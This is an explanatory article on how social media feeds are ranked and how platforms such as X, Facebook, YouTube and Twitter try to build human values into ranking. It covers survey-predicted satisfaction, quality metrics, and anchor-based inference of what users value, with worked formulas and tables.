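# Ranking recommendations by human and ethical values

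## How feeds are ranked and what a positive value objective is

A recommender system is software that picks items for a person from a large pool and ranks them, usually without a search query. Recommender systems fill social media feeds, the home screens of video and music services, and the front pages of some news sites. Most rank items mainly by predicted engagement (clicking, liking, commenting, sharing or watching). Platforms also remove or demote items they consider harmful. A smaller line of work tries to rank the acceptable items by a value such as care for others, constructive disagreement or an informed public.

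*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) aims to provide a shared vocabulary for this work, and uses an existing definition of values as "what a person or group of people consider important in life". Attempts to build such values into ranking now include predicting survey answers, measuring approval across opposing political groups, using language models to score posts against written criteria, and giving users sliders to set themselves. Each changes some part of a ranking process that is much the same across platforms.

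### From a pool of posts to a feed

Stray and colleagues describe the common design in the 2024 journal version of their paper. In moderation, the first step, people and classifiers remove items that break the platform's rules. When a user opens the app, a fast, rough search narrows the remaining pool, which may hold billions of items, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A slower model then scores each candidate. Many systems finish with re-ranking, which reorders the selected items, for instance so that one topic does not fill the screen.

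X, formerly Twitter, publishes the code for its "For You" feed, which shows the steps in more detail. According to the documentation of its May release (X, 2026), the system draws candidates from recent posts by accounts the user follows and from posts by everyone else. To search the second group, one neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for every post, and the system retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters drop duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from blocked accounts or with muted words.

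Then comes prediction. A transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, takes in the user's past likes, replies and shares and estimates how likely this user is to take each of fifteen actions on each post. The actions range from liking, replying and lingering over a post to muting its author or reporting it. A weighted sum turns the fifteen probabilities into one number:

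ranking score = Σ wᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

Here P(actionᵢ) is the estimated probability of action i, wᵢ is the weight the company gives that action, and Σ sums the products over all actions. Likes, reposts and shares have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. X then lowers the scores of further posts by the same author, adjusts the scores of posts from outside the user's network, sorts the posts by score, and takes the top ones. A last filter removes deleted posts, spam and violent material, so some of X's moderation happens after ranking.

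The weights have a large effect on the ranking. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, an article on the Russian news site SecurityLab, reported that the weights X published on 13 August 2026 count copying a post's link 40 times as much as a like. A 1% chance that the user copies the link therefore adds as much to the score as a 40% chance of a like. X writes that it has eliminated every hand-engineered feature from the system and lets the transformer learn relevance from behavior, but someone still has to choose the weights.

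Both the weights and the predicted actions change over time. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, an analysis of the formula that Twitter released in 2023, noted that platforms change their weights frequently and that Twitter had already updated the released file once. In October 2026, X was developing models that better predict viewing time and completed reading, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026).

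### Four things a company can optimize

People often say that a platform "optimizes for engagement", which can mean several things. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a daylong workshop with 18 participants, including staff of seven large platforms. The paper distinguishes four levels of objective. One of these relies on a holdout group, which is a set of users whom the platform leaves on an older or simpler ranking to measure the effect of a change.

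| Level | What it settles | Period | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company goal | What a team or the whole company tries to raise | Ongoing | Daily active users, revenue |
| Holdout goal | Whether a team's changes, taken together, helped | 6 to 12 months | Difference in daily active users from the holdout group |
| Launch test | Whether to release one change | 1 to 2 weeks | Difference in clicks or impressions |
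| Ranking term | Which item goes above which | Every time the feed loads | Predicted probability of a click |

The levels can conflict. YouTube once lowered the ranking of videos that it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. After three weeks, people were watching 0.5% less. After three months, watch time had recovered and risen above that of a holdout group. YouTube would probably have rejected the change if it had relied on a two-week launch test that measured only watch time. Facebook saw the reverse when it gave a random group of users a ranking with fewer quality terms. Their impressions were up by about 0.4% after a month, but after two years they were less active than other users.

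If a company adds a value such as "informative" to its ranking formula but still approves launches based on clicks, it will drop the term once a test shows that the term reduces clicks.

### Why platforms rank by engagement

*Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) argues that company leaders care most about retention, meaning that people keep coming back, and would give up substantial engagement to increase it. Companies rank by engagement because experiments show that doing so increases retention. In the experiments the paper surveys, engagement-ranked feeds typically raise long-term daily active users by 1% to 9% and time spent by 10% to 99%, compared with chronological feeds.

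The longest-running public example comes from Twitter. When the company introduced its ranked timeline in 2016, it left 1% of users on a chronological feed, newest posts first, and kept that group for years. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Bandy and Lazovich in which these users had about 38% fewer impressions a day (an impression is one display of one post). When Facebook and Instagram tried largely chronological feeds for three months in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram.

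The 38% figure describes Twitter's whole production system, because its ranked feed used many terms besides predicted engagement. The chronological feeds in such experiments usually keep some quality filters and diversity rules. The experiments also measure only viewers, so they would not detect authors posting less when fewer people see their work. The holdout group's rate of "marginally abusive" impressions was about 8% higher than other users', so a chronological feed is a poor proxy for one with little abusive content.

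An impression count measures how much people scrolled, not whether they came away better informed or glad of the time they had spent. A more recent experiment with nearly 5,000 X users looked at political attitudes instead. According to Nature Asia's *X’s algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026), switching on the "For You" feed may move users toward more conservative opinions, and the effect persisted after they went back to a chronological feed. Political opinion is not among the fifteen actions in X's formula. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) attributes the feed's mismatch with users' values to conflicts within engagement.

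### Positive value objectives

A positive value objective is a term in the ranking that ranks some acceptable items above others because they serve a named value. An item is acceptable if it has passed moderation, and a value is named if someone has said that the term is meant to serve it.

Take four posts. D is harmful. The other three are acceptable, with these scores:

| Post | Engagement score E | Value score V | E + 0.6V | E − 0.6(1 − V) |
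|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.14 | 0.54 |

If the platform only removes D, it ranks the rest by engagement, in the order A, B, C. If it also adds 0.6 times the value score to the engagement score, the order becomes C, B, A.

Rewarding posts for value and penalizing them for lacking it produce the same ranking. In the last column, each post is penalized for the value it lacks, at the same weight, and the order is again C, B, A. This is because E − 0.6(1 − V) equals E + 0.6V − 0.6, so every post loses the same 0.6. A penalty that applies only to harmful posts moves D to the bottom but leaves A, B and C in order of engagement. The important difference is whether the term distinguishes between acceptable items. Stray and colleagues make a related concession when they write that the choice between speaking of "values"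 and of "harms" can be merely a linguistic convention.

The objective's effect on the feed depends on its weight. The three posts stay in the order A, B, C at any weight below 0.25. B comes first between 0.25 and 0.5, and C comes first only above 0.5. A platform can therefore announce a value and add a term for it, but give that term so little weight that the feed barely changes.

Some real ranking terms easily fit the definition. LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares "knowledge and advice" and uses the prediction in ranking. *Recommending With, Not For* (Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues, 2025) lists research systems whose direct objectives include energy savings, sustainability and access to capital, and treats them separately from "harm-aware" recommendation. X's negative weights on predicted blocks and mutes do distinguish between acceptable posts, but they fall outside the definition because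 they track only what the user is likely to do.

Other terms are harder to classify. X's August code contains bonuses for new authors, which are a positive value objective if X gives them to treat newcomers fairly, but serve retention if it gives them only to keep people posting. The arithmetic is the same either way, so an outsider cannot tell X's reason from the code.

### The case for them, and the first objections

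Harmful items make up a small share of most feeds, so removing them changes little of what most people see. Cunningham puts the prevalence of sensitive content, which includes nudity, abuse, hate speech and hyper-partisan politics, at typically around 0.1% or less. At that rate, about one post in a thousand is sensitive, and the platform still has to rank the other 999.

However, an average can hide a concentration of bad content among the most popular items. Facebook published lists of its 20 most-viewed links and posts in 2021 and 2022, and between 60% and 80% of them failed basic quality checks because the account was anonymous, the content was copied, a spam network had spread it, or it broke the platform's rules. An internal Facebook analysis from 2020 found that posts with very high reach, especially the top 1% or 2%, drew more "bad for the world" ratings from users than the average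 post and fewer "good for the world" ones. So a filter aimed at the most popular items can do more than the 0.1% suggests. But copied posts from an anonymous account are often within the rules. Much of this popular, low-quality material is allowed but ranks too high, so a better removal policy would not remove it.

The other main argument is that filtering out bad content doesn't determine how to rank what remains. Stray and colleagues point out that a news recommender should not promote false stories, but that this rule doesn't determine which true stories to select. If nobody supplies another criterion, the recommender ranks by predicted engagement by default. They add that it may be impossible to build a system that avoids the bad without defining the good, because the software needs some objective to maximize.

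Cunningham reports from inside the industry that engineers often defend engagement as the right criterion and consider it paternalistic to judge quality. Their view rests on revealed preference, the idea that people's behavior shows what they want. On this view, someone who watches ten videos about a celebrity divorce wants videos about celebrity divorces, even if they say they don't.

People's behavior on a feed doesn't always reflect what they want. They may act on poor information, out of addiction or under pressure. They may also have come to expect little, or want something the feed does not offer. Behavior can also be ambiguous. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a user who likes a picture of a star at the Grammys, where the like could be for the ceremony, the artist or the dress.

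Another approach is to ask people what they want instead, and their answers are called stated preferences. An item-level survey asks about one item, for instance whether it was worth the user's time. A user-level survey asks about overall experience, attitudes or well-being. Survey answers also have faults, because they change with the wording of the question and people tend to give answers that sound respectable.

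Users' stated preferences don't reliably support the designer's choices either. Cunningham writes that platforms that asked users directly have often been disappointed to find fairly positive attitudes toward content the platform considers sensitive. The charge of paternalism still has some force here, because a team that overrides both what people do and what they say needs a further justification. But ranking by engagement isn't neutral, since a company that counts a copied link as forty likes has already decided which behavior matters.

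### A catalogue of values

A designer who accepts the case still has to choose which values to promote. The journal version by Stray and colleagues lists 32, grouped under six themes: usefulness, well-being, legal and human rights, public discourse, safety, and societal values. They include entertainment, privacy, civic engagement, tradition and environmental sustainability. An appendix gives an interpretation of each value, indicators that might measure it, and a design that might promote it. For inspiration, the indicator is a psychological scale for feeling inspired, and the design is a classifier used to move inspiring posts up.

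The group began with four existing compilations of values, including one from a large BBC user research project, and revised its list after a workshop with about 40 people, almost all of whom lived in the United States. Expecting that bias, the group also drew on the feminist ethic of care, African philosophical traditions that emphasize bonds among people, and a set of global "techno-moral virtues". The paper does not rank the values or offer a procedure for choosing among them.

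The same feed can serve one party's values and fail another's. A user may want entertainment tonight, while society may have an interest in keeping users informed, which may take much longer to bring benefits. Content providers want a fair chance of being seen. Spotify, for example, tries to give exposure to less popular artists, whom a listener who only wants the hits might not choose. Ekstrand and colleagues also count the people an item is about as an affected party, such as a community in the news, even though they may never open the app.

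Values also differ in what they describe, which affects where in the pipeline they can go. Accuracy and inspiration are properties of a single item, so a designer can score each post for them and add a term to the weighted sum. Diversity is a property of a list, since ten accurate reports of the same event can each score well and still make a narrow feed. X's model scores each post independently of the other candidates, so the system has to add variety later, by lowering the scores of additional posts by the same author. Privacy, transparency and user control are properties of the whole system, so adding a bonus to a post's score can't produce them.

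### Turning a value into a number

Most entries in the catalogue are constructs, abstract qualities such as well-being or partisan animosity that researchers can measure only through indicators. To include a construct in a ranking formula, a team has to choose a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it.

Stray and colleagues work through the example of a news service that wants users to understand several political perspectives. The service's team first writes a question for human raters, such as whether a set of articles includes constructive contributions from multiple perspectives. The raters' answers supply good and bad examples, which a model uses to learn to score new lists. The ranking uses the model's output, which approximates the raters' judgment, which in turn approximates constructive diversity. It is a further assumption that more diverse reading will make people more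 tolerant, and the evidence for it is mixed.

Errors can enter at every step. Dwell time, the time a user spends on an item, is a common proxy for satisfaction, but it will overstate older people's satisfaction if they read more slowly.

Proxies can draw on user behavior, paid raters or surveys. Behavioral data is by far the most plentiful, while surveys reach only a small fraction of users. Several platforms therefore train models on survey answers to predict how other users would have responded.

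## Facebook and YouTube: ranking by predicted survey answers

YouTube began using survey answers to choose recommendations in January 2017. According to Arab News, which reported the change late that year, the company was surveying nearly 10% of its 1.5 billion users about the videos they enjoyed. In one version, users rated a video from the past week on a five-step scale from "one of the best" to "one of the worst". Jim McFadden, a YouTube engineer, said the idea came from watching a commencement speech by the writer David Foster Wallace. He thought the speech was very good, but nothing in YouTube's data showed how much he valued it.

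YouTube at first relied on clicks, which rewarded titles and thumbnails that promised more than the video delivered. It added watch time in 2012, and views immediately fell by 20%. But people also stay up late watching videos at random and regret it, as Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering, wrote in a 2021 post on YouTube's blog. The company therefore measures "valued watchtime", the time people spend on videos that they rate four or five stars out of five.

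### From a few answers to a score for everyone

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how the company turns survey answers into a ranking term for Facebook's short-video feed. Every day, Meta randomly selects some viewing sessions and asks one question about a video the person has just seen: "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Viewers answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta weights the answers to correct for some kinds of people being less likely to respond, then converts each answer to a yes or no.

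Meta trains a small model, called UTIS (User True Interest Survey), on these answers. Its inputs include the main ranking model's predictions of what the viewer will do, so it mostly has to learn how behavior relates to survey answers. It estimates the probability that a given viewer would be satisfied with a given video. Meta adds this estimate to the ranking formula for everyone, including people who have never seen the survey.

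The random sampling matters because a small share of users produces most of the likes and comments, and groups can organize to like or report a post. Nobody can volunteer for a random survey, but people can decline to answer, so Meta still needs the weights.

Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Retentive Relevance*, a 2026 paper by Meta staff, give the formula for a similar term on a large video platform that they do not name. If p is the predicted probability of a positive answer, then:

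final score = base score + boost − demotion

boost = α if p is above 0.76, otherwise 0

demotion = β × (0.38 − p) if p is below 0.38, otherwise 0

The company sets α and β. Videos at 0.80 and 0.95 both gain α, a video at 0.50 keeps its score, and a video at 0.18 loses 0.2β. The team chose the upper threshold so that 80% of the videos above it had positive answers, and the lower one so that 60% of the videos below it had negative answers. It did not adjust the scores of videos between the thresholds because the predictions there were too uncertain.

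Predictions of survey answers are often poor for any single item. Cunningham and colleagues report that one platform told a workshop its predictions typically had a correlation of around 0.2 with people's actual answers, although it could do better in certain cases. A correlation of 0.2 means the predictions account for about 4% of the variation in answers.

Such a weak signal can still be useful, because a feed shows only the top of a long list. Suppose a platform has 500 candidate videos and shows the ten with the highest predicted answers. If the scores follow a bell curve, those ten lie about 2.4 standard deviations above the average prediction. With a correlation of 0.2, their actual ratings would average about 0.5 standard deviations above the mean. Many of the ten would be poor choices, but on average they would be clearly better than ten random videos. The gain in a real feed would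 be smaller, since the prediction is only one of many terms in the ranking.

Several platforms at the workshop said that the same model performed differently across users and across subjects, such as cats and politics. A platform may therefore need to run extra surveys on the subjects where its model does badly.

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop said they were already using item-level surveys. The Knight-Georgetown Institute calls the use of surveys as recommendation signals "far from pervasive". Both can be true, because the workshop drew large companies interested enough in the subject to send staff.

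### Satisfied viewers of false videos

YouTube's executives acknowledged in 2017 that their survey could help misinformation spread. If a viewer said a video claiming the moon landing was faked was among the best of the week, YouTube would recommend it and similar videos more widely. Goodrow said the company would love it if the satisfaction measure pushed such videos down, "but people will report satisfaction on quite a variety of things". Guillaume Chaslot, who had left YouTube's recommendations team in 2013, said, "Users are not asking YouTube to optimize for truth."

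The viewer was satisfied and the survey recorded that correctly, so a better prediction model would not help. If YouTube also wants the videos it recommends to be accurate, it needs to measure accuracy separately.

It built one from human judgments. Evaluators consider, among other things, how much expertise a video's purpose requires, the reputation of the speaker and channel, and whether the video delivers what it promises. Medical doctors and other experts help with specialized subjects. Models trained on these judgments then score every video. In news and information, YouTube promotes videos with high authority scores and demotes "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. After it began demoting borderline videos in 2019, US watch time from recommendations of them to non-subscribers fell by 70%.

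The industry calls scores like these quality metrics. Unlike a predicted survey answer, which is specific to one viewer and one item, a quality metric gives an item the same score for every viewer. Goodrow wrote that the company's responsibility to society can take precedence over clicks, watch time and surveys. In these cases YouTube relies on its own judgment of what is true and important, and has to defend it.

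### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook also decided that time spent was a poor goal, but it first tried a different remedy. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed would favor posts likely to start conversations among friends and family over videos and articles that people take in passively. He argued that contact with people we care about is good for our well-being. The company called its new target "meaningful social interactions", or MSI.

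Facebook still used engagement as the proxy for the new value. It changed the weights on behavior it was already predicting, so that comments and replies counted for much more than likes, but angry replies counted too. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported, based on leaked internal documents, that Facebook's researchers had warned that the change rewarded outrage. They had found that publishers and political parties were making their posts more sensational to keep their reach.

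In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare the new ranking with a holdout group that had gone without the changes for six months, and found no difference in general well-being. A holdout test the same year found that the new ranking raised the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. In 2019 an internal document described the results on three measures as non-significant or barely significant: satisfaction, relevance, and whether the feed showed people who were important to the user. The last result reflects worst on the change, because that measure is the closest to what the change was supposed to achieve.

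With 100,000 respondents, a large effect on well-being would probably have shown up, although few ranking changes detectably move such broad measures. The holdout design also could not have detected the harm that the internal critics described. If a newspaper writes angrier headlines to do well under the new formula, people in the holdout group see them too, so both groups are worse off by a similar amount and comparing them does not reveal the harm. The null result is therefore good evidence that the reordering itself did little for the people who received it, but weak evidence about the effects on politics and news.

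Facebook later reversed part of the change. In 2021 it stopped ranking political posts higher based on predicted comments and shares. Two other platforms at the workshop said they also used modified rules to rank civic and health content.

### "Worth your time" and "good for the world"

In May 2019 Facebook also began asking people in surveys which links were worth their time, and in August it extended the question to photos and videos, according to its post *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (2019). Gupta (2021) confirmed in *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* that the answers to "Is this post worth your time?" informed the order of posts. People were completing tens of thousands of feed surveys a day, according to Social Media Today.

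The best public result on this question comes from a 15-day test in 2020, in which Facebook added predicted survey answers to its ranking of political content and views of misinformation fell by 12%. The figure comes from a leaked internal document, and two weeks is too short to tell whether users, or the people who write misinformation, would have adapted.

The drop is also a little surprising, because Cunningham writes that people often rate misinformation as "informative" and "worth my time". But when a platform adds a survey term, the other terms, mainly predicted engagement, count for less. Adding survey answers can therefore reduce misinformation even if they raise its ranking, as long as they raise it less than clicks and shares do. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) provide some independent support in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social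 media*, where they found that Twitter's engagement ranking amplified hostile posts that users said made them feel worse.

How much a survey helps depends on its wording. Participants in the workshop had often found that users answered differently when asked whether a post angered them and whether it would anger other people, or whether they liked a post and whether it was good for the world. A person may, for example, enjoy a cruel joke about a politician and still think the world would be better without it.

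The answer scale also matters. Participants said it is hard to get any answer except 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. "Worth your time" is a low bar, so the answers barely separate somewhat worthwhile posts from very worthwhile ones, which leaves a model little to learn from. YouTube dealt with this in one survey by making four of the five options positive: "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding".

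Because wording affects answers so much, a company can choose the wording that gives the answers it wants. Several platforms told the workshop that they had tried different questions to find ones that matched their existing quality scores. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this lets platforms "find an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial intervention".

Their example is "Is this post good for the world?", which Facebook was asking by 2020. They report that, according to former Facebook employees, the company chose the question because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. They cite a 2023 essay by Cunningham, who writes more broadly that platforms compare possible questions with their internal measures of quality and sensitivity, and gives "is this good for the world?" as an example of the awkward wording that results. The general point is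 supported by an internal Facebook document, which describes the question as a way to support "demotion models that would reduce unwanted negative experiences". The narrower claim about misinformation rests on the recollections of former staff.

Cunningham also writes that platforms want to show less sensitive content without appearing to judge it, which gives them a motive to use surveys. In 2020 Facebook told News Feed engineers to avoid words such as "trust", "quality" and "authority", and to speak only of user preferences. A survey lets the company say it is demoting a post because users dislike that kind of post.

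If Facebook did choose the question this way, it decided in advance which opinions to collect, and the answers are weaker evidence than they seem. If a team tries twenty questions and keeps the one whose answers best match its misinformation classifier, it can't cite those answers as independent proof that users agree with the classifier, because it would have discarded the question if the answers hadn't matched. The users' answers are still sincere, and the question may be a good one.

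Platforms also use survey answers to judge ranking changes that are not based on surveys. In 2022 Facebook trained a model on light forms of negative feedback, such as clicks on the X in a post's corner, to predict when people would dislike a post. People gave negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Even so, adding the model to the ranking raised "worth your time" by 3.3% and agreement that posts lead to useful political discussions by 4.3%, and reduced "viral inflammatory content" by 8% to 10%.

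### What quality terms do to long-run use

Facebook also trained a model to predict which posts users would call "bad for the world", and demoted those posts. Early tests made objectionable content less visible, but people opened Facebook less often, according to a November 2020 New York Times report cited by The Information. A Facebook spokesman told The New York Times that there are "tensions in virtually every product decision we make".

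Other demotions, such as YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos, have had the opposite effect on use, at least in the long run. Goodrow, quoted in a book by the investor John Doerr, said that watch time had fallen by 0.5% after three weeks but recovered by three months. In the 2021 post, Goodrow wrote that watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with placing no limits on such videos. Goodrow gave no margin of error, and the company has an interest in people believing this account.

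Facebook's holdout group with fewer quality terms is a second case. The terms that mattered most there were those against clickbait and "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show advertisements. The 0.4% rise in impressions after one month comes from a 2019 internal document. The journalist Jeff Horwitz reported in a 2023 book that these users were less active after two years, and Cunningham and colleagues repeat this without a number. We therefore know the direction of the long-run effect but not its size.

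People click on a clickbait headline before they know whether the article is any good, so engagement measures how appealing an item looks. Each disappointing article makes the feed slightly less attractive, but the damage takes months to appear in the figures. Cunningham compares ranking by engagement to selling apples only by their looks, which would leave shoppers with beautiful, bland apples.

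Cunningham also gives a formula for how much weight quality should have if a company cares only about retention. Let E be an item's predicted engagement and Q its quality, both measured in standard deviations from the average. Let a be the correlation between engagement and an item's effect on retention, b the correlation between quality and that effect, and c the correlation between engagement and quality. If all of these follow a joint bell curve, then:

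expected effect on retention = [(a − bc) × E + (b − ac) × Q] / (1 − c²)

If a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, engagement predicts retention better than quality does. When engagement and quality are unrelated (c = 0), engagement gets a weight of 0.3 and quality gets 0.1. When engaging items tend to be worse (c = −0.3), the weight on quality rises to about 0.21, while the weight on engagement rises only to 0.36. The more engagement favors bad items, the more weight a purely commercial platform should give quality. These numbers are only an illustration. Real platforms can't observe an item's effect on retention directly and have to infer it from experiments.

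The formula also explains why "bad for the world" turned out differently. Cunningham distinguishes low-quality content, such as spam and misleading headlines, from sensitive content, such as abuse and hyper-partisan politics. Demoting low-quality content often helps retention, while demoting sensitive content often hurts it. Users asked what is bad for the world may well have named both kinds. A company usually needs a reason other than retention to demote sensitive content.

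### From "worth your time" to "will you come back?"

Most of these results are several years old, and some come from products that have since changed a great deal, but the method is still in use. YouTube's help page lists satisfaction surveys among the main signals behind its recommendations, and a page for creators gives "long-term viewer satisfaction" as one of YouTube's two goals. Search Engine Journal's *How YouTube's Recommendation System Works In 2025* (2025), based on an interview with a senior YouTube director, reports that satisfaction and feedback play an important role alongside watch time.

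Meta's post on UTIS has the most detailed recent figures. Before the new model, Meta used rules of thumb to guess from behavior which videos matched a person's interests. According to survey answers, only 48.3% of the videos the rules picked were matches (precision), and the rules found only 45.4% of the videos that viewers called matches (recall). UTIS raised precision to 63.2% and recall to 66.1%.

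Meta then tested the model on over 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of the platform's rules fell by 0.34%. The company also reports better retention, but does not say how much better or how long the test ran. Since Meta trained the model to predict survey ratings, the better ratings are mainly evidence that the training worked. The fall in violations is small but more informative, because Meta did not train the model to reduce them.

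These figures partly fill a gap in the public evidence on whether survey models correlate with long-term retention. At the workshop, several platforms said that at least one of their survey models did and that others did not, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on the question.

Bakhshi and colleagues compared three survey questions. Between December 2024 and January 2025, Meta surveyed users in 18 countries and got about 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each question. One group said whether a video was worth their time, another said how well it matched their interests, and a third said how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. The team then tried to predict who would come back the next day, first from behavior and background data alone and then with one survey answer added.

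| Information used | Correct predictions, all users | Correct predictions, users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior and background only | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Plus "worth your time" | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Plus match with interests | 78.2% | 73.1% |
| Plus likelihood of returning | 83.0% | 76.0% |

Only the last question made a significant difference. Five percentage points is a lot for one answer to add to 28 days of behavior, though it is perhaps unsurprising that people who say they will come back are more likely to do so.

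The result for interests and Meta's report that UTIS, which relies on the same question, improved retention may both be true. A person's answer about one video may be a poor predictor of whether they will return tomorrow, but a whole feed of better-matched videos may still lead more people to return.

When the team added predicted answers to the return question to a live ranking for 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026, or about three extra sessions per ten thousand. Reported content fell by 1.36% and "not interested" clicks fell by 2.6%. (The paper calls these changes percentages in one place and percentage points in another, but only a percentage makes sense for a count such as sessions.) According to the paper, neither the next-day predictions nor the two-week test can establish long-run value to users.

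The return question still measures a stated preference, and using it made the feed slightly less annoying by these measures. But it is about the outcome the company wants. The "good for the world" question was at least about a value beyond the platform, and users could answer the "worth your time" question with a judgment against the platform. A company that chooses survey questions by how well they predict retention has a reason to drop both.

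The loss would vary by subject. For videos about motivation, learning and do-it-yourself projects, people's answers to the return question correlated with "worth your time" at 0.69 on average. For celebrities, technology and fashion, the correlation was only 0.51, so people are more likely to plan to come back for videos on these subjects even when they don't consider them worth their time.

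## Twitter: inferring what users value from what they do and say

Facebook and YouTube use surveys to learn what users value. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) proposes a way to estimate value from users' behavior instead, and fits its model to data from millions of Twitter users.

The method assumes that a user either values an item or does not. Nobody can observe this, but it affects what the user does, so clicks, replies and retweets are evidence of it. The item's score is the probability that the user values the item, given everything the user did with it. A platform could train its ranking model to predict this score instead of a hand-weighted sum of actions.

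Behavior alone can't define the hidden variable, because a model fitted only to patterns in behavior might capture the difference between active and passive users instead of value. The designer therefore has to pick an anchor, one behavior whose relation to value they are willing to assume. Twitter's team used the "See less often" button, assuming that nobody presses it on an item they value.

### How the anchor works

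Suppose people press the button on 1% of the posts they don't value and on none of the posts they do. Now take all the posts that users clicked and then left within a few seconds, and suppose that 0.4% of them draw the button. If users valued none of these posts, the rate would be 1%. Therefore:

share of posts not valued = 0.4% / 1% = 40%

The other 60% are valued. The platform can repeat the calculation to score every pattern of behavior without anyone choosing weights.

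The 1% is also inferred, from the team's assumption that users value half of all items. If users press the button on 0.5% of all items, and only on items they don't value, they press it on 1% of the unvalued half. Had the team assumed that users value only a fifth of items, the rate would be 0.625%, and 64% of the posts in the example would count as unvalued. The patterns would stay in the same order, so the assumption matters little if the platform ranks by this score alone, but it matters more if the platform adds the score to other terms.

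The calculation is wrong if the 1% rate does not hold for every pattern of behavior. People who have clicked on a post know more about it and may be more likely to press the button. If they press it on 2% of the unvalued posts they have clicked on, then a rate of 0.4% among all clicked posts means that only 20% of them are unvalued. The calculation is also wrong if people sometimes press the button on posts they value, perhaps because they are getting too many notifications. If they press it on 0.1% of valued posts, the unvalued share in the original example falls from 40% to a third.

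### What the model inferred

Milli and colleagues applied the method to Twitter's recommended notifications, such as a message that several people had liked a tweet, and not to the main feed. They used three days of data. Their proof that the data determine the score needs three assumptions about the anchor:

- The button carries information about value, whatever else the user did.
- Pressing it does not cause any of the other behaviors.
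- Once a user has pressed it, their earlier behavior adds nothing about whether they value the item. This holds automatically if nobody ever presses the button on an item they value.

The model also has to specify which behaviors depend on others, since a user has to open a tweet before replying to it. The team tried three sets of dependencies. The table gives the estimated probability that a user values a notification, given one behavior.

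| Behavior | All behaviors independent | Required steps included | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | −1.19 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Watch the video | −0.48 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Reply | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Like | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Retweet | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Linger over 20 seconds | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.99 |

The model produces a negative probability, which is impossible, when a behavior goes with more button presses than the model can explain. In the worked example, a press rate of 1.5% would imply that 150% of the posts were unvalued. The team found that people often clicked on a notification to see what it was about before pressing "See less often". The first two versions of the model ignored this, so a click counted as evidence against value. The full model lets clicking and opening affect the chance of a press, and it raised the estimate for a click from 0.32 to 0.65.

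To estimate that effect, the team compared notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had chosen. The team assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones. Users surely valued some of the random ones, and the paper calls the approach a heuristic to use with care.

Some of the model's inferences would be hard to write by hand. A long spell of activity in the app is strong evidence of value (0.91) if the user opened the notification from the phone's home screen, but much weaker evidence (0.64) if they clicked it when already in the app. Other results are less convincing. According to the paper, people may reply to something because it angers them, yet a reply scores 0.93. Someone who enjoys arguing with strangers has no reason to press "See less often", so the model would count the argument as valued.

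The team revised the map when the results looked wrong and accepted it when they looked reasonable, which is a weak test. It did not compare the scores with survey answers or report what happened when Twitter ranked by them. The paper reasonably argues that engagement figures could not have validated the scores, which were meant to measure something other than engagement. It recommends that platforms check whether such scores agree with survey answers and whether more users complain or leave.

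### Users who disagree with themselves

The anchor model gives each user a single opinion of each item. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) instead models each user as two selves, one impulsive and one reflective. In its example, a party guest has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes the host will take it away.

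In the model, a user sees one item after another. After each item there is a probability q that the reflective self still wants more. There is also a probability p that the item makes the impulsive self go straight on to the next one, which the paper calls moreishness. An item is worth v on average while the reflective self is interested and nothing afterwards, and W is the value of doing something else instead. Then:

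average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the items that the reflective self wanted. The second covers the items the user scrolls through after that, each at a loss of W. The reflective self decides whether to open the app at all, and does so only if it expects a net benefit. With v = 3 and W = 1, the formulas give:

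| Content | q | p | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Holds interest for longer | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| More moreish still | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

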